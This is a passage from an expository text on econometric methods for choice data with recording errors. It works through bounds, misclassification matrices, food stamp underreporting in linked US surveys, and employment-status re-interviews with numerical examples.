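Lewbel also observed that the same data could arise with every record correct if some people always make the same choice. Suppose a fraction α0(x) of people with characteristics x always choose 1, a fraction α1(x) always choose 0, and the rest choose according to F. The share choosing 1 is then α0(x) + [1 − α0(x) − α1(x)] F(v + xβ), which is also the equation for recording errors. The theorem identifies α0(x) and α1(x) but does not distinguish error rates from shares of people who always make the same choice. The workers who lose their jobs in plant closures are a one-sided example, since they always move, whatever their index.

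Suppose 35% of people voted yes at one of the prices in the red knot survey. If the survey recorded 23% of true no votes as yes and made no other errors, the true share in favour is (0.35 − 0.23)/0.77, or 16%. If instead 23% of people would vote yes at any price, the true share is 35%, made up of those 23% and another 12% who accept this price. That 12% is 16% of the remaining people.

The difference does not matter to a campaign that wants to know which characteristics make persuadable voters more likely to say yes, because it needs only β and F, which are the same in both stories. But the two stories give very different answers about what people prefer. If the unconditional yes votes are real, a correction for recording errors would remove the strongest preferences in the data. If they are errors, they can dominate the result unless the analyst removes them. By the cautious method that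 Parsons and Myers use, average willingness to pay is $2,254 per household when the survey includes prices up to $10,000, but $102 if it stops at $200. The median is $89 in both cases, but it also depends on which story is true, because a recorded yes share of 50% would mean a true share of 35% if α0 were 23%.

In a mixed case, a person can always say yes and have the answer recorded correctly, but would not pay if the bill were real. *Testing for Hypothetical Bias in Contingent Valuation* looks for such people in surveys about the Catawba River in North Carolina and the Saginaw wetlands in Michigan. Using a statistical model that allows for different kinds of yes, the researchers found two groups in both datasets. They suggest that one group would pay and the other would not. This is plausible, but the grouping alone cannot confirm it because the surveys contain no real payments.

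Asking everybody twice would help distinguish random errors from people who always say yes. If 23% of true no votes turned into yes at random, only about 5% of people who would really refuse to pay $10,000 would say yes both times. If the 23% are people who always say yes, 23% would say yes both times. Asking twice would not detect an error that repeats, such as a respondent misunderstanding the question the same way each time.

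### Bounds on a 60–40 majority

Most datasets have no variable that satisfies Lewbel's conditions. An analyst may still be able to put an upper limit on the error rates, which narrows the range of possible preferences.

Suppose that 60% of recorded choices are for A and 40% are for B, with 1 standing for A as before. The true share of A is (0.60 − α0)/(1 − α0 − α1). If neither error rate exceeds 10%, the true share is lowest when α0 is 10% and α1 is zero, so that every error favours A. This gives 0.50/0.90, or 55.6%. The share is highest when α0 is zero and α1 is 10%, so that every error favours B, which gives 0.60/0.90, or 66.7%. In a logit model, the utility difference could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.69, compared with 0.41 for the uncorrected data. A is preferred throughout this range, but the largest utility difference is about three times the smallest.

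A's majority is quite robust to recording errors. If the two error rates add up to less than 1, A's true share is above one half whenever α0 − α1 < 0.20. This holds as long as α0 is below 20%, whatever α1 is. In general, errors can create a false majority only if α0 exceeds α1 by at least the recorded lead, which is 20 percentage points here. With a recorded 52–48 result, a true majority would be guaranteed only if α0 − α1 were below four percentage points.

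The range for the true share depends on the kind of limit as well as its size. *Skip Sequencing* (Manski and Molinari, 2008), a paper on questionnaire design, gives formulas for two kinds. One limits each error rate, as above, and the other limits only the share of all records that are wrong. If at most 10% of all records are wrong, the true share of A lies between 50% and 70%, so A may not have a majority. This range is wider because all the errors could be in the same direction. Ten of every 100 people could have chosen B but been recorded as choosing A, whereas with α0 capped at 10% and a true share of 55.6%, only 4.4 of every 100 could. Horowitz and Manski derived the same ranges in 1995 from a model in which an unrelated value sometimes replaces the true one. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains their distinction between corrupted data, where errors may depend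 on the true answer, and contaminated data, where they don't and the range is therefore narrower.

The same limits are much less informative when an option is rare. In a 1990 survey of older American men, 7.3% reported needing help with bathing or showering. Manski and Molinari allowed for error rates of up to 25% and found that the true share could be anything from zero to 9.7%. When they limited only the overall share of wrong records to 25%, the upper end rose to 32.3%. They had no validation study for this survey and based the limit on studies of other groups, in which the share of wrong answers was at most 17% or 36%. The range is therefore only as credible as the assumption that the limit holds for this survey.

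### Molinari's direct misclassification approach

Caps are only one kind of information about errors. Molinari (2008), in *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data*, provided a general way to use whatever an analyst knows, which she called the direct misclassification approach. It writes the link between true and recorded shares as a system of linear equations. With two options, one equation is the central equation, for A's recorded share, and the other is its counterpart for B:

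recorded share of B = α1 × true share of A + (1 − α0) × true share of B

The coefficients of the two equations form a matrix of error probabilities. The analyst lists the restrictions this matrix must satisfy, rather than estimating it, and finds all the possible true shares that fit the records under at least one permitted matrix. The 2005 working-paper version, *Identification of Probability Distributions with Misclassified Data*, mentions validation studies, economic theory, psychology and knowledge of how the data were collected as sources of restrictions. It applies the method to the types of pension plan that Americans reported in the Health and Retirement Study.

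For the 60–40 majority, successively stronger restrictions have the following effect.

| Assumption about the errors | True share of A |
|---|---|
| At most 10% of all records are wrong | 50% to 70% |
| Neither error rate exceeds 10% | 55.6% to 66.7% |
| Neither exceeds 10%, and α1 is at least as high as α0 | 60% to 66.7% |
| The two rates are equal and at most 10% | 60% to 62.5% |
| Both rates are exactly 10% | 62.5% |

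The third row needs no further measurement. It might follow from knowing that people are embarrassed to admit choosing A, so votes for A go missing more often than votes for B. This is enough to show that the recorded share does not exaggerate A's support.

Two independent readings of the same choices can replace assumed limits. Kunz, Augustin and Küchenhoff (2010), in *Partially Identified Prevalence Estimation under Misclassification using the Kappa Coefficient*, derive bounds from how often two examiners agree. They assume that the examiners have the same error rates, that these add up to less than 1, and that the examiners err independently given the truth. Suppose two clerks read the same paper ballots, each counts 60% for A, and they agree on 81% of the ballots. A's true share is then between 48% and 71%. A's majority is certain only if the clerks agree on more than 84% of them. The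 agreement rate doesn't reveal which way the errors go, and if both clerks misread the same smudged ballots, the independence assumption fails and the range may be wrong.

### Bounds from a variable with two values

Mondal and Wang's bounds, used earlier for a training programme, also need an excluded variable, but it can have as few as two values. As in Lewbel's theorem, the error rates can depend on a person's other characteristics in any way. The two rates must sum to no more than 1, and a mild technical condition must hold, which it does whenever the variable changes the recorded share.

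As before, α0 can be no higher than the lowest recorded share, and α1 can be no higher than one minus the highest. With Lewbel's extreme values, these upper bounds would equal the error rates. If the recorded share ranged from zero to one, both bounds would be zero and there could be no errors.

In the training example, 50% of eligible people and 10% of the others reported taking part. The table shows what extra assumptions add to the original bounds.

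| Extra assumption | True share, eligible | True share, others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% to 100% | 0% to 20% |
| Nobody falsely claims to have taken part | 50% to 100% | 10% to 20% |
| Participants misreport at least as often as others | 50% to 100% | 0% to 20% |
| α0 is at most 5% and α1 at most 20% | 47% to 63% | 5% to 13% |

Mondal and Wang treat all three kinds of assumption. For the third row, their formula gives a lower bound of 44% for eligible people, because it limits each error rate separately. Solving for the two rates together raises that bound to 50%. They note that participants in social assistance programmes misreport more often than non-participants, but that the reverse may be true for education, where people may claim qualifications they lack.

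Partial checks can justify the second row. Denteh and Nguimkeu show that when errors run in both directions, verifying only the people who report taking part leaves errors in one direction. If the analyst then counts only verified participants, the remaining errors are participants who did not report taking part.

Ranges for the true shares lead to ranges for preferences. With a logit and no extra assumption, the utility difference between taking part and staying out is below −1.39 for ineligible people. For eligible people it is above −0.22 and has no upper limit. Without an assumed curve, a range can show at most whether a majority would choose to take part, and the range for eligible people does not show even that. Mondal and Wang also derive bounds from a variable that affects the errors but not the choice, such as whether an interview takes place in person or by phone.

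Mondal and Wang compared their method, which estimates a range for the coefficient, with the likelihood estimator of Hausman and colleagues on simulated data. True 1s were recorded wrongly up to 20% of the time and true 0s between 20% and 40%, depending on a characteristic x whose true coefficient was 1.5. With 2,000 observations and a true probit curve, the likelihood estimate of this coefficient was typically off by 0.24, and the ends of the estimated range by 0.33 and 0.36. When the unseen part of utility had a Cauchy distribution, which produces many more extreme values, the likelihood estimator's error rose to 0.44, while the errors of the range hardly changed. The comparison slightly favours Mondal and Wang's method, because they fixed another coefficient at its true value to set the scale.

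The application to real data concerns college attendance among 3,613 people in a 1976 US survey, 27% of whom reported attending. The excluded variable is whether a person grew up near a four-year college. This clearly could affect attendance, but people who live near a college may also be more likely to count a few evening classes as attending one. If the effect of growing up near a college is set to 1, the estimated effect of one more unit of parents' education is between 0.03 and 0.09, and the effect of being Black is between −1 and −0.33. The signs of both effects are therefore clear, but their sizes are uncertain by a factor of three.

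On the same data, the likelihood estimator gave negative coefficients for everything, including parents' education and living near a college. Mondal and Wang take this as a sign that wrong assumptions about errors or the curve can reverse an estimated effect. It seems more likely that the numerical search for the maximum likelihood failed. With the reported coefficients, the index is below −32 for every person in the sample, so under a probit everyone would have practically no chance of attending college, and all the recorded attendance would be error.

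## Food stamp reports: errors that vary with the person

The job-change and college studies had no official record of who had changed jobs or attended college, so nobody could check the corrected estimates. Such records do exist for food stamps, the US government benefit for buying groceries. Meyer, Mittag and Goerge (2022), in *Errors in Survey Reporting and Imputation and Their Effects on Estimates*, linked payment records from Illinois and Maryland to three national household surveys from the early 2000s: the Current Population Survey (CPS), which also supplied the American job-change data; the American Community Survey (ACS), the country's largest general household survey; and the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), which asks about benefits in the most detail.

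Many households that qualify for food stamps do not take them. Economists therefore treat participation as a choice and study which households find the benefit worth the paperwork and possible embarrassment. Other households go without because their income is too high, and economists cannot infer their preferences from this. To limit this problem, Meyer and colleagues studied participation only among households with incomes below twice the official poverty line, although some of those would not have qualified either.

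To link the data, the Census Bureau replaced the social security numbers in the payment records with anonymous codes and then looked up the codes of the people in the surveys. A household counts as a true recipient if the payment records list any of its members during the period the survey asked about. The results for all linked households in the two states were as follows.

| Survey | True share receiving | Recorded share | Recipients recorded as non-recipients (α1) | Non-recipients recorded as recipients (α0) |
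|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPP | 5.95% | 6.14% | 22.8% | 1.64% |
| ACS | 7.49% | 5.69% | 33.1% | 0.73% |
| CPS | 8.69% | 5.20% | 49.0% | 0.84% |

In an earlier working paper with the same title, Meyer, Mittag and Goerge (2018) put the shares of recipients who did not report receiving food stamps at 23%, 35% and 50%.

The SIPP total is almost exactly right, but only because the errors nearly cancel. Although α0 is only 1.64%, it applies to the 94% of households that did not receive food stamps, so about a quarter of the households that the SIPP lists as recipients did not actually receive them.

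Some of these errors come from the Census Bureau, which fills in the answer of a similar household when a household skips the question. In the ACS, this procedure assigned food stamps to 28% of the non-recipients who had skipped the question. It affected less than 2% of households but produced 38% of all false reports of receipt. In the CPS, it made the opposite error for 80% of the recipients who had skipped the question, recording them as non-recipients.

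The linked records also contain errors. If the only member of a household who received food stamps has no code, the household counts as a non-recipient, and its correct "yes" looks like an error. Meyer and colleagues conclude that such problems probably make α1 look lower than it is and α0 look higher, so true underreporting may be somewhat worse than the table shows.

### Which households the surveys got wrong

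Among low-income recipients, the chance of an error depended on the household. If the head of the household was 50 or older, the ACS and the Illinois part of the CPS were 9 to 15 percentage points more likely to miss the food stamps, with other characteristics held constant. The SIPP showed no such difference. The Maryland part of the CPS was 14 points less likely to miss food stamps in older households, but that sample had only 136 recipient households. All the surveys missed food stamps more often in nonwhite households than in white ones, by 5 to 11 points. The SIPP was 17 points more likely to miss them in households with poor English.

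Respondents were more likely to miss spells on food stamps that were short or long past. Each extra month of receipt lowered the chance of an error by two to five percentage points, and in the SIPP each month since the last payment raised it by four points. False reports of receipt were more common among households that said they received cash welfare, which suggests that some respondents confused the two programmes.

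Celhay, Meyer and Mittag (2024), in *What leads to measurement errors?*, looked for the causes of reporting errors in linked records from New York. They found that people forget older payments, and that some report payments from before the period in question. Recipients were more likely to report receiving benefits if they lived in a ZIP code where many others did too. This pattern appeared only when an interviewer asked the questions, as one would expect if embarrassment were the reason.

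### The parts of the bias

Let x be a characteristic such as age, P(x) the true probability of taking food stamps and r(x) the recorded one. If both error rates can vary with x, the central equation becomes

r(x) = α0(x) + [1 − α0(x) − α1(x)] P(x)

The recorded effect of x is the change in r per unit of x. Writing a prime for such a change, the product rule gives

r′ = (1 − α0 − α1) P′ + (1 − P) α0′ − P α1′

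The term with P′ is the true effect, shrunk by the usual factor. The other two terms are differences in error rates that look like differences in behaviour. If the error rates are the same for everyone, α0′ and α1′ are zero and only attenuation remains. If the error rates vary from person to person, the extra terms can shrink the effect further, exaggerate it, or reverse its sign. The sign reverses when the extra terms together oppose the true effect and are larger than its shrunken value.

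When an option is rare, the weights on the extra terms make a difference in α0 matter much more than an equal difference in α1. At the ACS participation rate of 7.5%, a difference of one percentage point in α0 between two groups distorts the comparison as much as a difference of 12 points in α1.

Meyer and Mittag derived the bias for parametric models, allowing errors to depend on both characteristics and unseen causes of the choice, and found that in most situations it shrinks estimates toward zero. Probit models have a further source of bias, because even constant error rates compress strong preferences more than mild ones. The coefficient on a feature that mostly separates people near the ends of the scale can therefore shrink more than the coefficient on one that separates people in the middle. Meyer and Mittag warn that probit coefficients may not keep their signs or relative sizes even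 when errors are unrelated to characteristics. When errors are related to characteristics, marginal effects may not keep theirs either.

### Two groups with the same preference

Suppose that low-income households are split into two groups of equal size, one with heads under 50 and one with heads 50 or older, and that 60% of each group take food stamps. α0 is 1% in both groups, but α1 is 30% in the younger group and 42% in the older one, a gap within the range that Meyer and colleagues found.

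| | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Recorded share | 42.4% | 35.2% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 65.7% | 54.3% |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The recorded shares differ by seven points, and a logit would estimate a utility difference of 0.30 between two groups with identical preferences. An analyst might conclude that older people are too proud to accept food stamps, when they are only less likely to report them. If 70% of older households took food stamps, their recorded share would be 40.9%, still below the younger group's, so the estimated effect of age would have the wrong sign.

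The Illinois ACS data show a similar pattern. In the survey answers, households headed by someone in their fifties were 9.8 percentage points less likely to receive food stamps than those headed by someone in their forties, but in the payment records the difference was 4.1 points. Earlier researchers had puzzled over why so few older people took food stamps, and underreporting explains a good part of the gap here. The CPS data do not show the same pattern.

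### Errors related to unseen reasons

Errors can also depend on e, the unseen part of utility. Suppose group A has an index of −1 and group B an index of 1, so that in a logit 27% of A and 73% of B take food stamps. Households in A take part only if e is above 1, so all of A's recipients have strong reasons the analyst cannot see. B's recipients also include households with e between −1 and 1. If half of the recipients in that range forget to mention their food stamps and everyone else answers correctly, the survey will record 27% of A but only 50% of B as recipients. The estimated utility difference falls from 2 to 1, even though recipients with the same e are equally likely to forget in both groups.

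The result is different if forgetting depends on total utility, the index plus e. Suppose that households forget their food stamps whenever total utility is between 0 and 1, because they barely found the benefit worthwhile. The survey then records 12% of A and 50% of B. The estimated utility difference is still 2, the true value, although the survey misses 56% of A's recipients and 32% of B's. Forgetting has the same effect on the records as lowering everyone's index by 1, so food stamps look less attractive to both groups but the difference between the groups is unchanged. With a continuous characteristic in place of two groups, the job-change study's estimator, which assumes constant error rates, would put them at zero, because the recorded choices follow a logit curve exactly.

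How badly a coefficient is biased depends on why people misreport, and survey answers alone seldom show why. So knowing that the error rate is high, or even that it differs greatly between people, is not enough to judge the size of the bias.

### Testing the corrections against the records

Meyer and Mittag used linked records to estimate who takes food stamps from people's true choices. They then compared this estimate with the results of several correction methods, six by Denteh and Nguimkeu's count. Estimators that assume errors are unrelated to people's characteristics were sensitive to the assumed curve. When that assumption about errors was false, these estimators made the bias worse in every case that Meyer and Mittag examined.

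The example with two age groups shows how a correction can make an estimate worse. The average error rates are 1% and 36%, so the correction divides every recorded difference by 0.63. Here errors created the whole difference between the groups, and the correction widens it from 7 percentage points to 11. Dividing by 0.63 would be right for a real difference in behaviour that errors had shrunk. The correction would also help a little if older households took part less often but reported more accurately, because errors would then hide some of the real gap.

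Estimators that let errors vary with a person's characteristics did well if they had validation data or an accurate model of misreporting. Knowing the total rate of underreporting also helped. An analyst can often get this rate without linking records, by comparing the number of recipients in a survey with the number the government paid. Meyer and Mittag found that adding this kind of information made estimators less sensitive to mistakes in the model of misreporting. This makes sense because the estimator would otherwise have to infer the size of the errors from the shape of the curve, and the total rate limits how large they can be.

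But a total cannot show who misreports. In the example, knowing that 60% of all households take food stamps would not show that the two groups are equally likely to take them. Errors in opposite directions also cancel in a total. The survey count was 24% too low in the ACS and 40% too low in the CPS, while the true α1 rates were 33% and 49%. In the SIPP the count was 3% too high, so an analyst who looked only at the total would have seen no underreporting.

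### The predicted-probabilities estimator

An analyst with linked records for everyone would need no correction, but more often the records cover only some of the people or places of interest. Bollinger and David developed a method for this situation in 1997, using SIPP data from 1984. Meyer and Mittag call it the predicted-probabilities estimator, and Denteh and Nguimkeu describe its two steps.

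The analyst first uses the validation data to estimate how the chance of a false "no" among true recipients depends on age, income and other characteristics, for example with a probit. A separate model for true non-recipients gives the chance of a false "yes". The two models predict an α0 and an α1 for any household whose characteristics are known.

The second step uses the main survey, which has only the recorded answers. The analyst inserts each household's predicted error rates into the equation for r(x), uses a probit or logit curve for P(x), and finds the coefficients that make the recorded answers most probable. Unlike the job-change estimator, this method does not need the tails of the curve to separate errors from preferences, because the error rates come from the validation data. The standard errors must account for the uncertainty in those estimated rates.

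The method works even when errors depend on e. In the example where half of the recipients with weak unseen reasons forgot, α1 is zero for group A and 32% for group B. The analyst could estimate both rates from validation data, then divide B's recorded 50% by 0.68 to get the correct 73%. The analyst needs only the right average error rate for people with given characteristics, as long as the validation data come from the same population as the main survey.

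### Whether error rates carry over

That condition is hard to meet. The records that Meyer and colleagues linked cover only two states and about four years, and researchers need special clearance to use them at secure Census Bureau facilities. Error rates changed even over this short period. In the Maryland part of the CPS, the share of recipients recorded as non-recipients had risen above 60% by 2004. Error rates also differ widely between the three surveys, and differences between programmes or states cannot explain this, because Meyer and colleagues linked the same payment records to all three.

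Error rates are likely to differ from place to place. If people are more open about food stamps where many of their neighbours receive them, as in New York, then α1 will be higher where participation is rare. Error rates can also change even if people's memory and honesty stay the same. In the example with forgetful households, if a more generous benefit raised A's index from −1 to 1, A's α1 would rise from zero to 32%, because the new recipients would be those with weak unseen reasons, who often forget.

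*Correcting for Misreporting of Government Benefits* (Mittag, 2016) proposes a method for researchers who can't access the restricted linked data. Someone with access estimates how likely a household is to be a true recipient, given its answer and characteristics, and publishes the estimates. Other researchers can then combine them with the public survey. In the example, 31% of the younger households that answer "no" are really recipients, so an analyst could count each of them as 31% recipient and 69% non-recipient.

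In the New York sample of the ACS for 2008–2010, 26% of recipients did not report food stamps and 1.2% of non-recipients did. Mittag's method closely reproduced the results from the linked records there. He then applied the New York estimates to the whole country and compared the resulting distribution of food stamp spending across areas with official figures. The method often cut the survey's discrepancies by a factor of five or more. It did better than corrections that used no linked records, though some of those also helped considerably. The corrected data suggest that food stamps reduce poverty by 75% more than the survey shows.

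These results are encouraging, but matching spending by area is an easier test than recovering the preferences of different kinds of household. The published probabilities also depend on both the error rates and how common food stamps are. If only 30% of younger households took food stamps, and their error rates stayed the same, the share of true recipients among those answering "no" would be 11% instead of 31%. An analyst who applied the original figure would greatly overcorrect. To use the probabilities in another place, the characteristics in the model have to account for most of the difference in participation between the two places.

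Denteh and Nguimkeu avoid the need for outside records by using surveys that verify only one of the two possible answers. In Ghana, interviewers asked people who said they belonged to the national health insurance scheme to show their card. If a card proves membership, a verified "yes" means that the person is a member and said so, and the estimator models these two events separately. Using the verified answers in an ordinary model does not remove the bias and can reverse the signs of estimated effects. In the Ghanaian data, ordinary models linked education, religion and ethnicity positively to membership, while the new estimators linked them negatively. Simulations favour the new estimators when misreporting is related to the choice, but the Ghanaian survey has no record of true membership to show which signs are right.

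### What the uncorrected answers get right

Reversals on that scale were unusual in the food stamp data. Meyer and colleagues estimated the effects of many characteristics on participation, first with survey answers and then with payment records. The sign differed for only 21 of 115 effects: 4 of 46 in the ACS, 6 of 27 in the SIPP and 11 of 42 in the CPS. Most statistically significant effects remained significant. This is a strong result for the CPS, which missed half the recipients. The results fit Meyer and Mittag's prediction that marginal effects tend to keep their sign.

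Some of the reversals are probably noise. In the Maryland ACS data, the effect of a college degree went from +1.1 to −1.5 percentage points, with standard errors of about four points. Others would have misled a researcher. In the CPS answers, participation in Maryland was flat between survey years, but in the records it rose by 3.3 points a year, after allowing for changes in household characteristics.

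The sizes of the effects were less reliable than their signs. In the Illinois part of the CPS, single parents were 5 percentage points more likely than families with several adults to report receiving food stamps, but 13 points more likely to actually receive them. Relative sizes, which an analyst needs to compare the importance of two characteristics, also differed between the survey answers and the payment records. In the Illinois ACS answers, being in one's fifties instead of one's forties lowered participation by nine-tenths as much as being a single parent raised it, compared with less than three-tenths as much in the payment records.

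## Employment status and occupation: errors among three or more options

With two options, a wrong record can only name the other one. With three or more, the bias also depends on which wrong option the record names. Suppose that 50% of commuters travel by car, 30% by bus and 20% by train. A survey records every car and bus trip correctly but lists 30% of train trips as bus trips, perhaps because many train passengers take a bus to the station. The two rates α0 and α1 can't describe such errors. The analyst needs a misclassification matrix, which gives the probability that each true option appears in the data as each possible record:

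| Recorded as | True car | True bus | True train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Train | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Every column adds up to 1 because every trip gets exactly one record. To find an option's recorded share, multiply each entry in its row by the true share for that column, then add the results. The car's recorded share is 50%, the bus's is 30% + 0.3 × 20% = 36%, and the train's is 0.7 × 20% = 14%. If p is the list of true shares, r the list of recorded shares and M the matrix, then

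r = Mp

p = M⁻¹r

The second line inverts the matrix to recover the true shares. Here it amounts to two steps:

true train share = 14% / 0.7 = 20%

true bus share = 36% − 0.3 × 20% = 30%

Inversion fails if the records of one option match a mixture of the records of others. With two options, this happens only when α0 + α1 is 1. With three, it can happen even when the most common record for each option is the right one. Suppose another survey records 50% of car trips as car, 10% as bus and 40% as train. For bus trips the figures are 10%, 50% and 40%, and for train trips 30%, 30% and 40%. Train trips then produce the same records as an even mixture of car and bus trips, so no amount of data would show how many people took the train. This can't happen if the survey records every option correctly more than half the time.

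### Errors that exaggerate a preference

In a logit, the utility difference between two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their shares. The first survey's errors have these effects:

| Comparison | True utility difference | Recorded utility difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bus over train | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| Car over train | 0.92 | 1.27 |
| Car over bus | 0.51 | 0.33 |

The errors make the preference for the bus over the train look more than twice as strong as it is. With two options and equal error rates, errors can only weaken a preference. Here they weaken one preference and strengthen two, because some train choices are recorded as bus choices. If the true shares of bus and train were 20% and 30%, the survey would record 29% and 21%, making the bus look more popular than the train.

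Errors can also create an effect where none exists. Suppose 10% of all commuters switch from car to train because train tickets become cheaper, while the true share of bus commuters stays at 30%. The recorded bus share rises from 36% to 39%, because the survey lists some of the new train passengers as bus passengers. An analyst might conclude that cheaper train tickets make buses more attractive.

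### Error rates from re-interviews

Poterba and Summers (1995), in *Unemployment Benefits and Labor Market Transitions*, applied a misclassification matrix to the CPS, which classifies people as employed, unemployed (without a job but looking for one) or out of the labour force. Moves between these groups are only partly choices, since finding a job also requires a willing employer, but workers largely decide for themselves whether to stop looking.

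The Census Bureau supplied the error rates. About a week after the original survey, it contacted some households again and asked about the same week. For part of this sample, the second interviewer compared the two sets of answers and tried to settle with the household which was right. Poterba and Summers took the result as the truth. The re-interviews from May 1976, covering 7,079 people, gave this matrix:

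| Recorded as | Truly employed | Truly unemployed | Truly out of the labour force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 99.05% | 3.56% | 0.53% |
| Unemployed | 0.16% | 86.02% | 0.25% |
| Out of the labour force | 0.79% | 10.41% | 99.23% |

The survey records most people's employment status correctly but misclassifies one in seven unemployed people, usually as out of the labour force.

Poterba and Summers then followed 908 people who were unemployed in May 1976 to see what the survey recorded in June. They treated the May status as certain, because these people had also completed a six-page questionnaire about their job search. For June they used a multinomial logit, the extension of the logit to several options. If staying unemployed has a utility of zero, and V(E) and V(N) are the utilities of employment and of leaving the labour force, the true probability of employment is

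P(E) = exp(V(E)) / [1 + exp(V(E)) + exp(V(N))]

Each utility depends on characteristics such as marital status and the size of the person's unemployment benefits. The first row of the matrix turns the true probabilities into the probability that the survey records a job:

P(recorded E) = 0.9905 × P(E) + 0.0356 × P(U) + 0.0053 × P(N)

The other rows do the same for the other two records. The rest works as in the job-change study, except that Poterba and Summers hold the error rates fixed.

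| | No correction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a job within a month | 25.7% | 23.3% |
| Chance of leaving the labour force within a month | 12.4% | 4.8% |
| Expected unemployment without benefits | 2.06 months | 2.78 months |
| Expected unemployment with benefits worth half of previous pay | 3.18 months | 4.32 months |

On these estimates, about 60% of the people whom the survey listed as having left the labour force were still looking for work. Benefits lengthen unemployment by 1.5 months after correcting for errors, compared with 1.1 months before. Poterba and Summers conclude that the correction strengthens the effect of benefits. In percentage terms, though, benefits lengthen unemployment by about 55% in both cases, and the coefficient of benefits on finding a job moves only from −1.15 to −1.19.

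The correction matters more for people who stop looking for work. Benefits worth half of previous pay appear to reduce the monthly chance of leaving the labour force by about 9 percentage points without the correction, and by under 3 points with it. Both estimates are imprecise, but a 9-point reduction is hard to believe if the true chance of leaving is only about 5%.

The June records give almost no evidence of errors, because the correction raises the log-likelihood by only 0.3. All the information about the errors comes from the re-interviews. Poterba and Summers treat the error rates as known exactly, so their standard errors leave out the uncertainty in those rates.

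They suspected that errors were more common among people who had recently been unemployed, because many people report being unemployed one month, out of the labour force the next and unemployed again in the third, when they also report a long, unbroken search for work. They therefore tried a second matrix, based on a guess, in which the survey lists 21% of the unemployed as out of the labour force. With this matrix, the coefficient of benefits on finding a job rose by 25%.

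That result deserves little weight, because the guessed matrix doesn't fit the data. Even if everybody who failed to find a job had kept looking, these error rates would have led the survey to record about 17% of the sample as out of the labour force, but it recorded only 12.4%. Inverting the matrix gives a true share of −7.5%, and the log-likelihood is 28 points worse than without correction. An impossible share like this suggests that the assumed error rates are too high.

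Using a single error matrix for everyone is also doubtful. According to the re-interviews, the survey listed 14% of unemployed women as out of the labour force, compared with 8% of unemployed men. As with food stamps, this gap in error rates can look like a difference in behaviour. Poterba and Summers acknowledge the problem but lacked error rates for more detailed groups.

### When the re-interview is wrong too

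Re-interviewers can also make mistakes, and some seem to have avoided finding errors in the original answers. Poterba and Summers (1986), in *Reporting Errors and Labor Market Dynamics*, compared re-interviewers who could see the original answers with others who could not. The first group reported a different status for 3.0% of people, compared with 5.4% for the second. Poterba and Summers suspected that some interviewers copied the original answers to avoid having to resolve conflicts. They therefore took the frequency of conflicts from the second group, and used the first only to judge which of two conflicting answers was usually right.

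Errors in the re-interview can bias the matrix in either direction. Suppose that 1,000 people are truly unemployed and the survey lists 150 of them as out of the labour force, an error rate of 15%. If 50 of the 150 repeat the mistake in the re-interview, the analyst will count them as truly out of the labour force. The estimated error rate is then 100 out of 950, or 10.5%.

Suppose instead that the re-interview records all the unemployed correctly but wrongly lists as unemployed 100 of the 10,000 people who are truly out of the labour force. An analyst who trusts the re-interview will think that the survey missed 250 of 1,100 unemployed people, an error rate of 23%. A 1% error in a large group can badly distort the estimated error rate for a small one.

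Several researchers have tried to estimate error rates without assuming that the re-interview is perfect. Gastwirth and Sinclair (1998), in *Estimates of the errors in classification in the Labour Force Survey*, estimated the error rates of both interviews, using a method from medical testing that compares groups with different unemployment rates but, by assumption, the same error rates. With two groups and three options, the two interviews yield 16 independent numbers to estimate 16 unknowns: two true shares for each group and six error rates for each interview. This leaves no data to test the assumptions. Men and women would be a poor choice of groups, given the gap in their error rates in 1976. The method also assumes that people who err in one interview are no more likely to err in the other.

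Gastwirth and Sinclair found that the survey understates unemployment more when true unemployment is high, which would happen if it always missed a similar fraction of the unemployed. They call the finding preliminary.

In *Estimating the Error in Labor Force Data Using Markov Latent Class Analysis*, Biemer and Bushery tried the same method on the 1996 re-interviews and estimated that the survey classified 68% of the unemployed correctly, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. Their own method, which uses three consecutive months of answers and no re-interviews, gave 74%. For 1993 it gave 82%, while older estimates based on re-interviews ranged from 85% to 89%. They suspect that repeated mistakes make the re-interview estimates too high, and that their own assumptions about how people move between groups make theirs too low.

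This disagreement affects the results on unemployment. Replacing the matrix from the 1976 re-interviews with Biemer and Bushery's 1993 matrix lowers the estimated monthly chance of finding a job from 23.3% to 20.5%, and the chance of leaving the labour force from 4.8% to 3.9%. The expected length of unemployment rises from 3.55 months to about 4.1. Error rates may have changed between 1976 and 1993, so the comparison shows how sensitive the results are to the matrix but doesn't provide a better estimate.

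### Counting the unknowns

Without re-interviews, the number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of options. With m options, each column of the matrix has m − 1 free entries, because its entries sum to 1. That makes m(m − 1) error rates, or 2 for two options, 6 for three and 56 for eight. The true shares add another m − 1 unknowns. *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues, 2004) gives the total as m² − 1. The recorded shares supply only m − 1 independent numbers, so with eight options an analyst has 7 numbers from which to estimate 63 unknowns.

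Some of the possible solutions only swap the labels. The recorded shares of 50%, 36% and 14% would also arise if 20% of commuters took the bus and 30% the train, and the survey recorded every train trip as a bus trip and 70% of bus trips as train trips. This corresponds to the mirror-image solution with two options. Three options can be relabelled in 6 ways, and eight options in 40,320 ways.

Swartz and colleagues discuss several restrictions that exclude these relabelled solutions. A common one is that each true option is more likely to be recorded correctly than as any particular wrong option. When the options have a natural order, such as ratings of health from poor to excellent, an analyst may also assume that records further from the true option are less likely. These restrictions are plausible for most surveys, but they still leave many possible solutions. Swartz and colleagues narrow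 the possibilities with prior distributions, which represent how plausible the analyst finds each error rate before seeing the data. They advise trying several priors, because even a large sample may not correct for a bad one.

An analyst can also assume that some errors never occur, or follow Molinari and accept a range of estimates. If the only possible error is recording train trips as bus trips, and it affects at most 30% of train trips, the true train share is between 14% and 20%, and the utility difference between bus and train is between 0.41 and 0.94.

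### Occupations without re-interviews

In *Estimation of an Occupational Choice Model when Occupations are Misclassified*, Sullivan (2006) estimated the matrix for eight broad occupations, including professionals, managers, sales workers and craftsmen. Sullivan used 10,573 observations of 954 white men aged 18 to 35 from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed a group of Americans since 1979. The survey asks people to describe their work, and coders assign each description to an occupation, so either the worker or the coder can cause an error.

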